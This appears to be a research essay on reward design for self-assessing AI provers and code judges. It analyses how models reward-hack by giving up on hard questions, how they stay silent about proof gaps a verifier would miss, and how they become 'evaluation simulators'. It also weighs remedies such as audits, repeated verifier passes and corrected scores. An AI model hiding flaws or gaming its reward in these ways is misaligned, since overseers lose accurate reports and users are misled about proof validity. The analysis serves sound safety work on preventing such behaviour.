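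Theorem 1 of Tan and colleagues shows that this adds little to properness. The first two properties hold under the general condition for a proper rule given earlier, and the third then requires only that $f(c) \ge g(c)$ as $c$ approaches zero. If an answer given with no confidence earns at least as much when it is right as when it is wrong, the same holds at every higher confidence. Tan and colleagues distinguish weak schemes, which merely don't reward bad behaviour, from strict ones, which penalise it. A reward for correctness alone is weakly non-hackable, because it never rewards a wrong answer but doesn't depend on the stated confidence.

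To show why a scheme that fails the third property is dangerous, they describe a model that mixes sincere and gibberish answers. Suppose the Brier score has twice the weight of correctness, and the model can answer a question correctly a quarter of the time. A sincere attempt with an honest confidence of 0.25 scores −0.125 on average. If the model instead tries only one time in five, writes gibberish otherwise and always states a confidence of 0.05, it is perfectly calibrated and scores −0.045 on average. Writing gibberish every time with a confidence of 0 scores 0, which is better than either. More generally, because $G$ is convex, pure gibberish beats the sincere attempt whenever some mixture does.

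Such a reward may favour gibberish on only some questions. Tan and colleagues warn that a model could then give up on hard questions while its overall accuracy rises, so the developer never notices.

### The link to penalties for wrong answers

The same schemes can be built from a quiz that Kalai and co-authors proposed for reducing hallucinations. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points for some threshold $t$. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above 75 percent. The marks in First Proof's third batch worked on the same principle.

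Much as Schervish combined users with different thresholds, we can combine quizzes at every threshold, each with a weight $w(t)$. By stating a confidence of $c$, the model in effect answers in all the quizzes with thresholds below $c$ and abstains in the rest. Its total reward is

$$f(c) = \int_0^c w(t)\,dt, \qquad g(c) = -\int_0^c \frac{t}{1-t}\,w(t)\,dt$$

With $w(t) = 2(1-t)$, the integrals give $1-(1-c)^2$ and $-c^2$, which is RLCR's reward. Tan and colleagues prove that every weakly non-hackable scheme is a collection of such quizzes plus one constant for right answers and another, no larger, for wrong answers. The difference between the constants is the margin in the weight condition. A Brier reward with weights of 0.76 and 0.24 is a set of quizzes plus a bonus of 0.52 for being right.

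A developer may want a model to decline hopeless problems. For this purpose, Tan and colleagues start from a non-hackable scheme and subtract $f(t)$ from the reward for right answers and $g(t)$ from the reward for wrong ones. They describe $t$ as the threshold below which abstaining is better, but if an abstention counts as a wrong answer with zero confidence, the actual threshold is higher. Applied to RLCR's reward with $t = 0.25$, the construction gives an honest attempt with probability $p$ of being right an expected reward of $(p - 0.25)^2$. Abstaining earns 0.0625, so an attempt earns more only when $p$ exceeds 0.5. The threshold $t$ is only the point above which a small increase in $p$ raises the expected reward. To make a model decline below 0.25 in this case, the developer would need to set $t$ to 0.125.

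### Training on both sides of the limit

Tan and colleagues then trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct under thirteen rewards. The questions came from HotpotQA and two collections of mathematics problems, BigMath and DeepMath-103K. A modified version of HotpotQA removes two paragraphs at random, so some questions lack the evidence they need. In every reward with a correctness term, a right answer with full confidence earned 1 and a wrong one with zero confidence earned 0. The training algorithm didn't divide by the standard deviation.

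The table shows accuracy after training for six of the rewards. The weight is $\beta$ when $\alpha = 1$, and the second column gives the success probability below which giving up earns more than an honest attempt.

| Reward | Giving up pays below | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Never | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.21 |
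| Brier, weight 1 | Never | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Brier, weight 2 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Log, weight 0.19 | Never | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| Log, weight 1 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Brier–log hybrid | Never | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.19 |

On the easy DeepMath questions, accuracy was 0.53 with correctness alone and 0.51 with the Brier score at weight 1. Doubling the Brier weight or using the log score at weight 1 reduced accuracy to almost zero. Accuracy fell in the same way on the medium and hard questions. By the end of a run, the model might answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

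The two log rewards are the clearest test of the weight condition, because they use the same formula with different weights. The model stated whole numbers from 0 to 100, which Tan and colleagues converted to confidences between 1/202 (about 0.005) and 201/202. A weight of 1 requires a floor of 0.27, far above the lowest confidence the model could state. A weight of 0.19 requires a floor of 1/203, just below that lowest confidence, so giving up no longer increased the reward. Accuracy on easy DeepMath questions was 0.53 at a weight of 0.19 and almost 0 at a weight of 1. The shape of the log score alone therefore can't explain the collapse.

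On the modified HotpotQA questions, accuracy fell more as difficulty rose, as the theory predicts. Compared with correctness-only training, the Brier score at weight 2 cut accuracy by 16 percent on easy questions, 45 percent on medium ones and 54 percent on hard ones. The log score at weight 1, which makes giving up worthwhile over a wider range, cut it by 68, 85 and 90 percent.

BigMath doesn't fit as well. The Brier score at weight 2 lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point at every level of difficulty, although the correctness-only model solved just 32 percent of the hard problems. This may be partly because the 32 percent is an average over very different questions. If a model solves a third of them almost every time and the rest almost never, it can give up on the rest without a visible loss of accuracy. Another possibility is that the model solved most of the other BigMath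 problems, so training kept rewarding it for trying. Tan and colleagues leave exactly when such hacking occurs to later work.

The contrast between the two versions of HotpotQA may also explain why Damani and colleagues saw no spoiling there with a log score. Their model trained on questions with missing paragraphs, but its reported accuracy of 59.5 percent is for questions with all the relevant evidence. A model that had learned to give up only when evidence was missing could still do well on those questions. In Tan and colleagues' runs on ordinary HotpotQA, the log score at weight 1 reduced accuracy only from 0.66 to 0.65.

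They also trained Qwen 3 4B on DeepMath and modified HotpotQA, and Gemma 4 E2B on modified HotpotQA. They describe the results as largely in line with the theory. Many of Qwen 3's responses on DeepMath had an invalid format, which affected its accuracy and calibration. All three models are small, so it is uncertain how readily a much larger prover would learn to give up.

### A safe rule that still lost accuracy

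The hybrid in the last row comes from Wu and co-authors. It scores a right answer $c$ and a wrong one $c + \ln(1-c)$, which corresponds to weighting the quizzes at all thresholds equally. It is strictly non-hackable by Theorem 1, but it reduced accuracy on DeepMath from 0.53 to 0.33 on easy questions, from 0.39 to 0.23 on medium ones and from 0.42 to 0.29 on hard ones.

Theorem 1 compares honest reports, but a model at the start of training is usually overconfident. A wrong answer given at the highest confidence the model could state is penalized 4.3 under the hybrid and about 1 under the Brier score at weight 1. A model that always states this confidence scores better by giving up unless its chance of being right is above 0.81 under the hybrid, or 0.50 under the Brier score. Lowering its stated confidence would raise its score more than giving up would, but the model may learn to give up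 first.

Results from other rewards in the experiment partly support this explanation. Tan and colleagues designed a family of non-hackable rules that differ in how severely they penalise overconfidence. On easy DeepMath questions, accuracy was 0.53 under a rule that deducts at most 0.17 for a confident mistake and 0.49 under one that deducts 1.7. But the explanation is incomplete, because the hybrid lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points on modified HotpotQA, where the chances of success were also mostly well below 0.81.

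The hybrid also gives a weak incentive to improve. An honest attempt with an even chance of success earns 0.15 under the hybrid, 0.25 under RLCR's reward and 0.5 under correctness alone. Under a safe rule, improvement never lowers the expected reward, but the gain may still be too small for noisy training to pick up.

The hybrid does protect users from overconfidence. If the true probability is 0.7, stating 0.9 lowers the expected reward by about 0.13 and stating 0.5 lowers it by about 0.05, whereas under the Brier score either error lowers it by 0.04. In the experiments, rules that penalise overconfidence more heavily generally produced less overconfident models. Reducing overconfidence may justify a small loss of accuracy in a prover that stops revising once its confidence in a proof is high, but the loss on DeepMath was not small.

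### Two collapses in a model that judges its own programs

*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains one model both to write programs and to judge them in pairs. The model scores each program in a pair from 1 to 10, and the training code rescales the score to a number $v$ between 0 and 1. Test cases determine whether the program is correct ($y = 1$) or not ($y = 0$). The reward for each program's score is $1 - |v - y|$ if $v$ is within 0.2 of $y$, and zero otherwise. The judgement's reward is the average over the pair.

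Singh and colleagues added the cut-off at 0.2 to prevent what they call the "safe bet collapse", in which the model gives every program a score near 0.5. Scoring-rule theory doesn't predict this collapse, because without the cut-off the reward is the linear rule, which favours extreme scores unless the program is exactly as likely to be right as wrong. The collapse may happen because an untrained judge can hardly tell right programs from wrong ones. If its beliefs stay near one half, extreme scores earn it barely more expected reward than scores near 0.5.

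The cut-off removes the reward for middle scores, but it doesn't make the scores honest. A judge that is 51 percent sure a program is correct still maximizes its expected reward by giving it the top score. This matters less to Singh and colleagues, who use the scores to rank programs, than it would to a user who wants a probability.

The other failure, the "empty solution loop", closely resembles spoiling. If the judging part of training includes pairs in which both programs are wrong, the model may start to write empty or trivially wrong programs because they are easy to judge. The theory predicts this when one reward covers everything the model writes and the judging term is heavy enough.

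But Singh and colleagues reward programs and judgements separately, so no program directly earns anything for being easy to judge. The loop therefore suggests that restricted credit may not be enough when the same parameters are used to write programs and judge them. One possible reason is their training algorithm, which compares each program's reward with the average for its group. If every program in the group fails, the correctness reward gives no signal. Training on judgements of those failures can then shift the shared parameters without any opposing signal from the correctness reward.

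Their remedy is to train the judge only on pairs with at least one correct program. A developer couldn't adapt this to a prover by rewarding agreement only when the proof is correct. The model would then face no penalty for overconfidence and would always claim certainty. The pairs avoid this problem because many of them still contain a wrong program that the judge has to recognise.

With both safeguards in place, Singh and colleagues found that a model trained to write and judge programs solved more problems at the first attempt than one trained only to write them, using the same number of sampled responses per problem. The share solved was higher by 2.9 and 2.7 percentage points on two versions of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and by 8.7 points on CodeContests, a set of competition problems.

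## 2026: when hiding a gap pays because the verifier would miss it

With suitable weights and a verifier that never sees the self-analysis, a prover has little to gain from spoiling and cannot lower its own verdict by admitting a flaw. It can still gain by staying silent about the flaw, because the agreement term compares its self-score with a verdict that may be wrong. For example, a prover might write an induction that fails when five neighbours have five different colours, and cover that case with the sentence "the remaining case is similar". When it comes to write the self-analysis, it has already detected that the case isn't similar.

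### A meta-score that ignores omissions

DeepSeek's meta-verifier offers no protection here, because the meta-score penalises false alarms but never omissions. Under the prompt that Shao and colleagues published, the meta-verifier must accept an assessment that names no flaws "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof. It must also disregard any favourable remark about the proof, justified or not. The model could therefore write that the last case is indeed similar to the others and get a meta-score of 1.

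This rule suited its original purpose, which was training the verifier. A verifier that gave a fatally flawed proof a 1 already lost its whole reward because the mathematician had given the proof a 0, so the meta-score only had to catch invented flaws. The prover's reward uses the verifier's verdict instead of the mathematician's grade, so omitting a flaw now lowers the prover's reward only if the verifier finds that flaw.

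### The miss probability at which silence pays

As before, $q$ is the miss probability and $m$ is the expected meta-score for a true disclosure. The thresholds below follow from DeepSeek's published formula, though Shao and colleagues don't derive them.

Suppose the gap is fatal, so the verdict is 1 if the verifier misses it and 0 if it doesn't. A model that hides the gap and claims a 1 earns the full agreement reward when the verifier misses the gap and nothing otherwise, which averages $q$. A model that names the gap and gives itself a 0 matches the verdict only when the verifier catches the gap, so it earns $m(1-q)$ on average. Hiding pays when

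$$q > m(1-q), \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \frac{m}{1+m}$$

For a minor gap, the verdict is 1 if the verifier misses it and 0.5 if it doesn't. Hiding earns $q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q)$, and disclosing with a self-score of 0.5 earns $m\,(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}q)$. Hiding pays when

$$q > \frac{2m-1}{1+m}$$

| Expected meta-score for a true disclosure | Hiding a fatal gap pays when $q$ exceeds | Hiding a minor gap pays when $q$ exceeds |
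|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 |

The threshold falls faster for a minor gap because hiding the gap puts the self-assigned score at most half a point off, which always earns at least half the agreement reward. The reward for truthfully disclosing the gap, however, shrinks with any drop in the meta-verifier's confidence that the disclosure is correct.

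The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ drop out of both thresholds, as they did for the best self-score on a finished proof, and a larger $\beta$ only widens the difference in reward between hiding and disclosing. At $q = 0.9$ and $m = 1$, hiding a fatal gap earns 0.192 more than disclosing it with DeepSeek's $\beta$ of 0.24, and it would earn 0.4 more with a $\beta$ of 0.5. Restricting credit to the right words doesn't move the threshold either, because the report's words would still earn the same agreement reward. Concealing the report from the verifier does help, because hiding a fatal gap is then rewarded more than disclosing it only from a miss probability of 0.50, compared with 0.24 at DeepSeek's weights when one judge reads everything.

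The model has two possible compromises, but neither scores higher than the better of hiding the gap and fully disclosing it. It could name the failing case, describe it as an omitted detail and give itself a 0.5, which earns at most $\tfrac{1}{2}m$ whatever the verdict. Or it could name the failing case and still predict a 1. That report would warn the user and forecast the verdict correctly, but the grade wouldn't fit the flaw, so the meta-score should be 0.5. At $q = 0.9$, the model would earn 0.45 for this report and 0.9 for hiding the gap.

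### How often verifiers accept flawed proofs

*AdvancedMathBench*, released in July 2026, includes a test of 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Experts read each proof to the end, marked every error, and separated fatal errors from those a small correction would fix. The table shows how often several models disagreed with the experts about whether a proof was valid.

| Verifier | Flawed proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected |
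|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 26.7% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 33.1% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 51.0% | 6.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.3% | 4.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% |

Three of these verifiers accept more than half of the flawed proofs. Even a prover that could detect only that its proof was flawed, not how well the flaw was hidden, would do best against those three by not disclosing the flaw. Against the other three, it would do better to disclose the flaw, as long as the meta-verifier reliably confirmed it.

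The test proofs are harder to judge than most because the researchers selected ones on which a smaller verifier gave different verdicts on different runs. An untrained model's typical mistakes are probably easier to catch. But training a prover on verdicts also favours flawed proofs whose errors are hard for a verifier to detect, so a set selected this way may fairly represent the proofs a verifier has to judge late in training.

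Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, trained verifiers of three sizes on about 20,000 labelled proofs. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, correctly judged 82.4 percent of the proofs in their test set, and the smallest, with 8 billion, correctly judged 76.8 percent. Among the 97 flawed proofs, the smallest verifier accepted 38 percent of those that rested on unjustified assumptions, 43 percent of those with incomplete logic and 44 percent of those with made-up conclusions. These figures imply that it accepted roughly 90 percent of the 141 valid proofs, so it was much less accurate on flawed proofs than its overall accuracy suggests. The five-colour induction has incomplete logic, as did more than half of the flawed proofs.

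Yang and colleagues also identify one way training can make a verifier lenient. A verifier can accept a proof in a few lines, but a proper rejection must locate the flaw, which takes longer to write. A common way of weighting the words in a training update strengthens short rewarded responses more than long ones, so early in training it reinforces superficial acceptances.

Verifiers commonly, but not always, lean towards acceptance. *Checking the Checkers* cites a test on problems with final answers in which a language-model verifier accepted 33.6 percent of wrong solutions and rejected 16.2 percent of correct ones. In a different test, another model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0 percent of wrong responses but rejected 39.2 percent of correct ones.

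The $q$ in the threshold is the miss rate for one particular gap, whereas these figures are all averages. If a verifier always misses a quarter of all flaws and always catches the rest, its average miss rate is 0.25, well below 0.50. A prover that could tell which flaws the verifier misses would still gain by hiding every gap among them.

### Why Brier and log scores don't help

Replacing the absolute error with a proper scoring rule gets the model to report its real probability of a good verdict instead of rounding it to one of three grades, but it doesn't remove the incentive to hide a gap the verifier would miss. Suppose the model is certain that the induction is incomplete but gives it a 0.9 chance of passing. Its score depends on the verdict, so its best report is 0.9.

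Under the Brier score, reporting 0.9 earns −0.09 on average and reporting 0.01 earns −0.88. Under the log score, the same reports earn −0.33 and −4.15. The log score penalizes near-certainty heavily, and here that penalty falls on the model that was right about the proof.

When the verifier is unlikely to miss a gap, a proper rule can give a less accurate picture of validity than DeepSeek's formula. With a miss probability of $q = 0.3$ and a reliable meta-verifier, DeepSeek's prover earns the most reward by naming the fatal gap and giving itself a 0. A prover trained with the Brier score alone reports 0.3. A user who read this as the chance that the proof is valid would be too optimistic, because the model's own estimate of that chance is zero.

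A verdict can still carry information about validity if the verifier's errors are unrelated to anything the model knows. Let $e_0$ be the probability that the verifier accepts a flawed proof, $e_1$ the probability that it rejects a valid one, and $b$ the model's probability that its proof is valid. The honest forecast of the verdict is then

$$c = b(1-e_1) + (1-b)e_0 = e_0 + (1-e_0-e_1)\,b$$

With GPT-5.5's error rates, $c$ ranges from 0.267 for a proof the model knows is flawed to 0.789 for one it knows is valid. This compresses the scale but preserves the order of proofs, and a user who knew the error rates could convert a report of 0.6 into a probability of about 0.64 that the proof is valid.

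This conversion fails once the model can tell which flaws the verifier misses. The user then can't know whether a report of 0.9 comes from a model that believes its proof is valid and allows for a 10 percent chance of an unfair rejection, or from one that has hidden a fatal gap well.

### Random errors and predictable ones

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* models an agent that answers questions and receives a reward of 1 when its answer matches an evaluator's best guess. If the evaluator's mistakes are noise, the agent may still do best by answering honestly. The paper calls a mistake learnable when the answer the agent considers most likely to be true differs from the answer it thinks the evaluator is most likely to give. The paper's first impossibility theorem states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that is optimal across the training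 conditions is dishonest. Such an agent is an "evaluation simulator", which gives the answer that the evaluator would believe.

The proof is that when the two answers to a question differ, the reward depends on matching the evaluator, so an optimal agent gives the evaluator's answer.

When a proof has a known fatal gap, the answer most likely to be true is "flawed". The verifier's most likely answer is "correct" exactly when $q$ is above one half, so the definition of a learnable mistake gives the same threshold as DeepSeek's formula with $m = 1$. If the meta-verifier sometimes rejects true disclosures, silence is the better strategy over a wider range than the theorem requires.

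A developer might respond by rewarding self-scores only on problems where she trusts the verdict, such as old contest problems with published solutions. The paper's second theorem concerns this case. An agent that reports what it believes and one that predicts the evaluator get the same rewards as long as the evaluator makes no mistakes. If the training method has no preference between equally capable agents, it may produce either one. The two agents behave differently later, on questions the evaluator would get wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a model learns from an engineer's labels to classify code as correct or incorrect, and after training it is given code with failures too subtle for the engineer to notice. A model that learned to predict the engineer would call that code correct.

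A prover of the second kind would do the same for its user after training. Even with no verifier running, it would still score a proof with a well-hidden gap as the verifier would have.

The theorems don't rule out better outcomes. The second shows only that a training method may produce an evaluation simulator, and real training methods favor some capable models over others. Nobody has shown whether a prover tends to become one. The theorems also define an honest answer as the agent's best guess, whereas a proper scoring rule scores a probability. The first theorem assumes that an answer affects the environment only through the reward. A self-score meets this assumption if the verifier doesn't read it, but the choice of proof does not.

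### What a prover could learn about its verifier

Whether a prover gains by hiding a gap depends on how well it can predict the verifier's mistakes. Some judges' mistakes are easy to predict. *Checking the Checkers* describes experiments in which researchers replaced an answer with a single symbol or a generic opening phrase for a chain of reasoning. Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6 percent of these empty answers on average, and GPT-4o accepted 14.6 percent. In other experiments, researchers searched a judge's own output probabilities for tokens that would mislead it, and raised the rate of wrong acceptances above 90 percent for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. More realistic additions to an answer had a much smaller effect. These judges compared answers with references, which is a different task from reading a proof, but the results show how regular a judge's mistakes can be.

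A proof's presentation also affects how accurately a verifier judges it. Yang and colleagues made versions of their test set in the styles of a maths forum, a textbook and a research article. Their 8-billion-parameter verifier correctly judged 76.8 percent of the original proofs, but only 68.5 percent of the textbook-style ones and 58.2 percent of the forum-style ones. They don't report whether the extra mistakes came from accepting flawed proofs or rejecting correct ones. If a style makes flaws easier to overlook, training a model on the verifier's verdicts would reinforce that style even if the model never planned to deceive.

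*AdvancedMathBench* also classifies the flawed proofs that verifiers accepted. Of the 112 that GPT-5.5 accepted, 66 percent had errors of reasoning, such as unjustified leaps, and 22 percent had structural errors, such as incomplete arguments. Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a much weaker model, accepted 251, in similar proportions. Gaps like the one in the five-colour proof are therefore among the errors that verifiers commonly miss, though shares of accepted proofs can't show whether a verifier is more likely to miss one kind of error than another. GPT-5.5 also overlooked many kinds of error that it seldom makes in its own proofs, so a prover may well recognise a flaw in its work that an equally capable verifier would miss.

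### Requiring every pass to accept

A developer can lower $q$ by running the verifier several times and counting a proof as correct only if every pass accepts it. If a gap has a 0.9 chance of escaping each of eight independent passes, it has a $0.9^8$, or about 0.43, chance of escaping them all. This is below the threshold for a fatal gap at $m = 1$ and just below the threshold at $m = 0.8$, so disclosure becomes the better policy. At $m = 1$, hiding is better only if the gap's chance of escaping a single pass is above 0.92 with eight passes, or 0.99 with 64.

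Combining the passes by majority vote would make the verifier more likely to miss a well-hidden gap, because a gap with a 0.9 chance of escaping one pass has a 0.995 chance of escaping at least five out of eight.

The weak point of the eight-pass rule is the assumption that the passes are independent. *AdvancedMathBench* uses the rule in its own grading pipeline and reports results with and without it on 94 held-out proofs. A single pass accepted 23 percent of the flawed proofs, and eight passes accepted 15 percent. Eight passes would have accepted less than 0.001 percent if they had been independent and every flaw had been equally hard to find. The results for valid proofs show the same dependence. A single pass accepted 81.4 percent of them and the eight-pass rule accepted 79.4 percent, whereas eight independent passes would have accepted 19 percent.

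The figures for flawed proofs fit a simple model in which the verifier always misses the same 15 percent and has about a 9 percent chance of missing each of the others, independently in each pass. One pass then misses 23 percent of flawed proofs on average, while eight passes catch nearly all of those outside the first group. The exact split is uncertain because there were so few test proofs, but for a gap in the first group, $q$ stays at 1 however many passes the developer runs.

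The benefit of repeated passes can disappear if the verifier might be unable to detect the gap at all. Suppose the prover thinks there is an even chance that the verifier can't detect the problem with the five-colour case, and otherwise expects each pass to miss it with probability 0.8. The chance of the gap escaping one pass is still 0.9, but the chance of it escaping all eight is now 0.58, so hiding it is again the better choice for the prover.

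Using different companies' models helps only if the models miss different errors. Yang and colleagues collected five judgements on each proof from three companies' models and kept a proof only when all five agreed. They grouped the proofs by the source of the problem, the model that wrote the proof and how they prompted it, then had people check a sample from each group. Twelve of the 30 groups failed because the unanimous judgements agreed with the human ones less often than required, and the required rate was never above 90 percent. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes AI-assisted research in economic theory, notes that an error passes undetected if the model that proposes a result and the model that checks it share a flawed lemma.

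Extra passes may achieve more if they check the proof in different ways. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) describes a progressive method that checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and discards the proof as soon as a check finds an error. Three rounds need at most seven checks. This method was the most efficient of the variants the paper tested and had the best results. For the five-colour proof, a later check would focus on the few lines containing "the remaining case is similar", which would make the missing argument harder to overlook.

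*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) takes this further with an agent that checks proofs step by step. The agent located the fatal flaw in all ten invalid research-level proofs, while the ordinary judges used for comparison missed the flawed statements entirely. It also accepted eight of eleven valid proofs, but stopped at unstated conventions in the other three, such as an assumption that a matrix has no zeros on its diagonal. Ten proofs are too few to establish a low miss rate, since an agent that misses a quarter of such flaws would still catch all ten about 6 percent of the time.

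Stricter rules also reject more valid proofs. If each pass wrongly rejects 10 percent of them, independently, eight passes together reject 57 percent. A prover that is sure its proof is valid should then expect a verdict of 0. The asymmetry of DeepSeek's meta-score helps here, because the prover could match that verdict only by inventing a flaw, which should earn nothing, or by reporting 0 without naming a flaw, which would halve its agreement reward. Claiming a 1 still has the highest expected reward, at 0.43 against about 0.28 for reporting 0 without a flaw.

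### Exact audits of a random sample

Another remedy is to replace some of the verifier's verdicts with correct ones. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives the example of a football referee, who does best to call what he believes if an infallible video check later decides his reward. An audit by mathematicians could give a prover the same incentive, provided that the developer picks the proofs at random and the prover can't predict which ones.

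Let $\rho$ be the share of proofs that the developer audits, and suppose that an audit always finds the gap. A hidden fatal gap then survives with probability $q(1-\rho)$, and disclosure is the better policy if

$$\rho > 1 - \frac{m}{(1+m)\,q}$$

For $q = 0.9$ and $m = 1$, the developer must audit more than 44 percent of proofs. With $m = 0.8$, she must audit more than 51 percent, or more than 63 percent if the gap is minor.

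Yang and colleagues needed about 90 hours to label 864 competition-level proofs, with two undergraduates reading each one and a third settling disagreements. At that rate, auditing 44 percent of 100,000 training proofs would take about 4,600 hours. To check the quality of their labels, Yang and colleagues had people examine only about 2.5 percent of the proofs in each accepted group. At $m = 1$, an audit rate of 2.5 percent can rule out hiding only for gaps that the verifier would miss with a probability below about 0.51.

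But the 44 percent figure assumes that the developer also applies the agreement term to unaudited proofs, where hiding a gap still earns a reward if the verifier misses it. She could instead apply the term only to audited proofs. Hiding a gap would then earn nothing, and disclosing it would earn $m$ if the proof was audited, so disclosure would have the higher expected reward at any audit rate above zero. The verifier could still supply the proof term. Auditing 1 percent of the same 100,000 proofs would take about 100 hours.

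Auditing would weaken the training signal, because only 1,000 of the 100,000 self-analyses would receive feedback on their honesty. The developer could increase the reward for each audited analysis, but this wouldn't add examples to learn from. If the model also stated the probability that each proof is valid, a Brier score on the audited proofs would elicit its degree of belief, which a score based on verdicts can't do.

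Chan's fine depends on a true probability that nobody observes. These audits avoid that difficulty because they depend on whether the proof is valid, which a mathematician can usually settle. But mathematicians also make mistakes, and a prover could learn to predict them if they are regular enough.

### Scores corrected for the verifier's error rates

Economists have studied how to pay forecasters when only an unreliable report of the outcome is available. Liu, Wang and Chen's *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) adjusts a proper score so that the errors in the report cancel out on average. For a proof, let $S(c,1)$ and $S(c,0)$ be the scores that a confidence of $c$ would earn if the proof were known to be valid or flawed. The developer sees only whether the verifier accepted it, so she needs a payment for each verdict that gives the right score on average:

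$$\text{accepted:}\quad \frac{(1-e_0)\,S(c,1) - e_1\,S(c,0)}{1-e_0-e_1} \qquad\qquad \text{rejected:}\quad \frac{(1-e_1)\,S(c,0) - e_0\,S(c,1)}{1-e_0-e_1}$$

A flawed proof passes with probability $e_0$ and fails with probability $1-e_0$. Averaging the two payments with these probabilities cancels $S(c,1)$ and leaves $S(c,0)$. The same calculation for a valid proof leaves $S(c,1)$. The method fails only if $e_0 + e_1 = 1$, because the verdict then carries no information about validity.

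With GPT-5.5's error rates and the Brier score, a model that reports 0 receives a score of −1.40 if the verifier accepts the proof and 0.51 if it rejects it. A model that reports 1 receives 0.40 if the verifier accepts the proof and −1.51 if it rejects it. If the proof is flawed and the errors are random, reporting 0 earns an average score of 0 and reporting 1 earns an average of −1, the same scores as if the developer knew the truth.

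But these payments use the verifier's average miss rate of 0.267. For the well-hidden gap with $q = 0.9$, reporting 0 averages −1.21 and reporting 1 averages 0.21. The best report of all is

$$\frac{q - e_0}{1 - e_0 - e_1} = \frac{0.9 - 0.267}{0.522} \approx 1.21$$

which the model must round down to 1. An uncorrected Brier score leads this model to report 0.9, while the corrected score leads it to claim certainty that a proof it knows to be flawed is valid. The correction stretches the compressed scale back to its full length, and in doing so it exaggerates any mistake that the model can predict.

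To fix this, the developer would have to use a separate miss probability for each kind of gap the prover can distinguish. Even the average rates are hard to find. *Replication Markets* (2020), which applies the method to forecasts about scientific claims, describes finding them as the remaining challenge. According to *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019), Liu and colleagues estimate the rates by comparing many forecasters' predictions across many events, and under certain assumptions the estimates approach the true rates as the numbers of forecasters and events grow. The developer could try the same with several provers and verifiers, but if they all tend to miss the same gaps, their agreement would look like accuracy and she would underestimate the miss rate.

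The rates also change during training, because a better prover's errors are harder to find. A value of $e_0$ measured at the start of a round would probably be too low by the end.

The correction amplifies noise as well. With GPT-5.5's error rates, the reward for a report of 0 or 1 changes by about 1.9 depending on whether the proof is accepted or rejected, compared with 1 for an ordinary Brier score. With Claude Opus 4.8's error rates, it changes by about 2.9. Training would need more proofs to detect the same difference in expected reward.

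### Asking about the verdict and the flaws separately

DeepSeek's prover has to use one number both to predict the verdict and to summarise the flaws it has detected, which it can't do when it predicts that the verifier will miss a gap. A developer could instead have the model report its probability that the verifier will accept the proof, and then describe the most serious flaw it has detected, if any. A proper scoring rule would reward the probability. A separate reward would add a fixed amount if the meta-verifier confirmed the flaw and deduct the same amount if it didn't.

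For the five-colour proof, the model could report 0.9 and name the failing case. The verifier doesn't read the report, so naming the case affects neither the verdict nor the score for the probability. Disclosing the flaw therefore raises the model's expected reward whenever the meta-verifier is more likely than not to confirm it, whatever the value of $q$. The design resembles OpenAI's confessions in this respect, but it also gives the developer a forecast of the verdict.

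The reward for honest reporting has to be separate from the reward for the proof, because adding them into a single total could again reward the prover for planting a flaw and admitting it. Even a separate reward only makes the prover's report more honest and doesn't improve its proofs.

The design also relies heavily on the meta-verifier, which must reject invented flaws as reliably as it confirms real ones. The comparison judges in the step-level study repeatedly rejected valid proofs over nonexistent logical gaps or unstated but ordinary conventions. If a meta-verifier accepted such objections, a prover could earn the reward by raising them against sound proofs.
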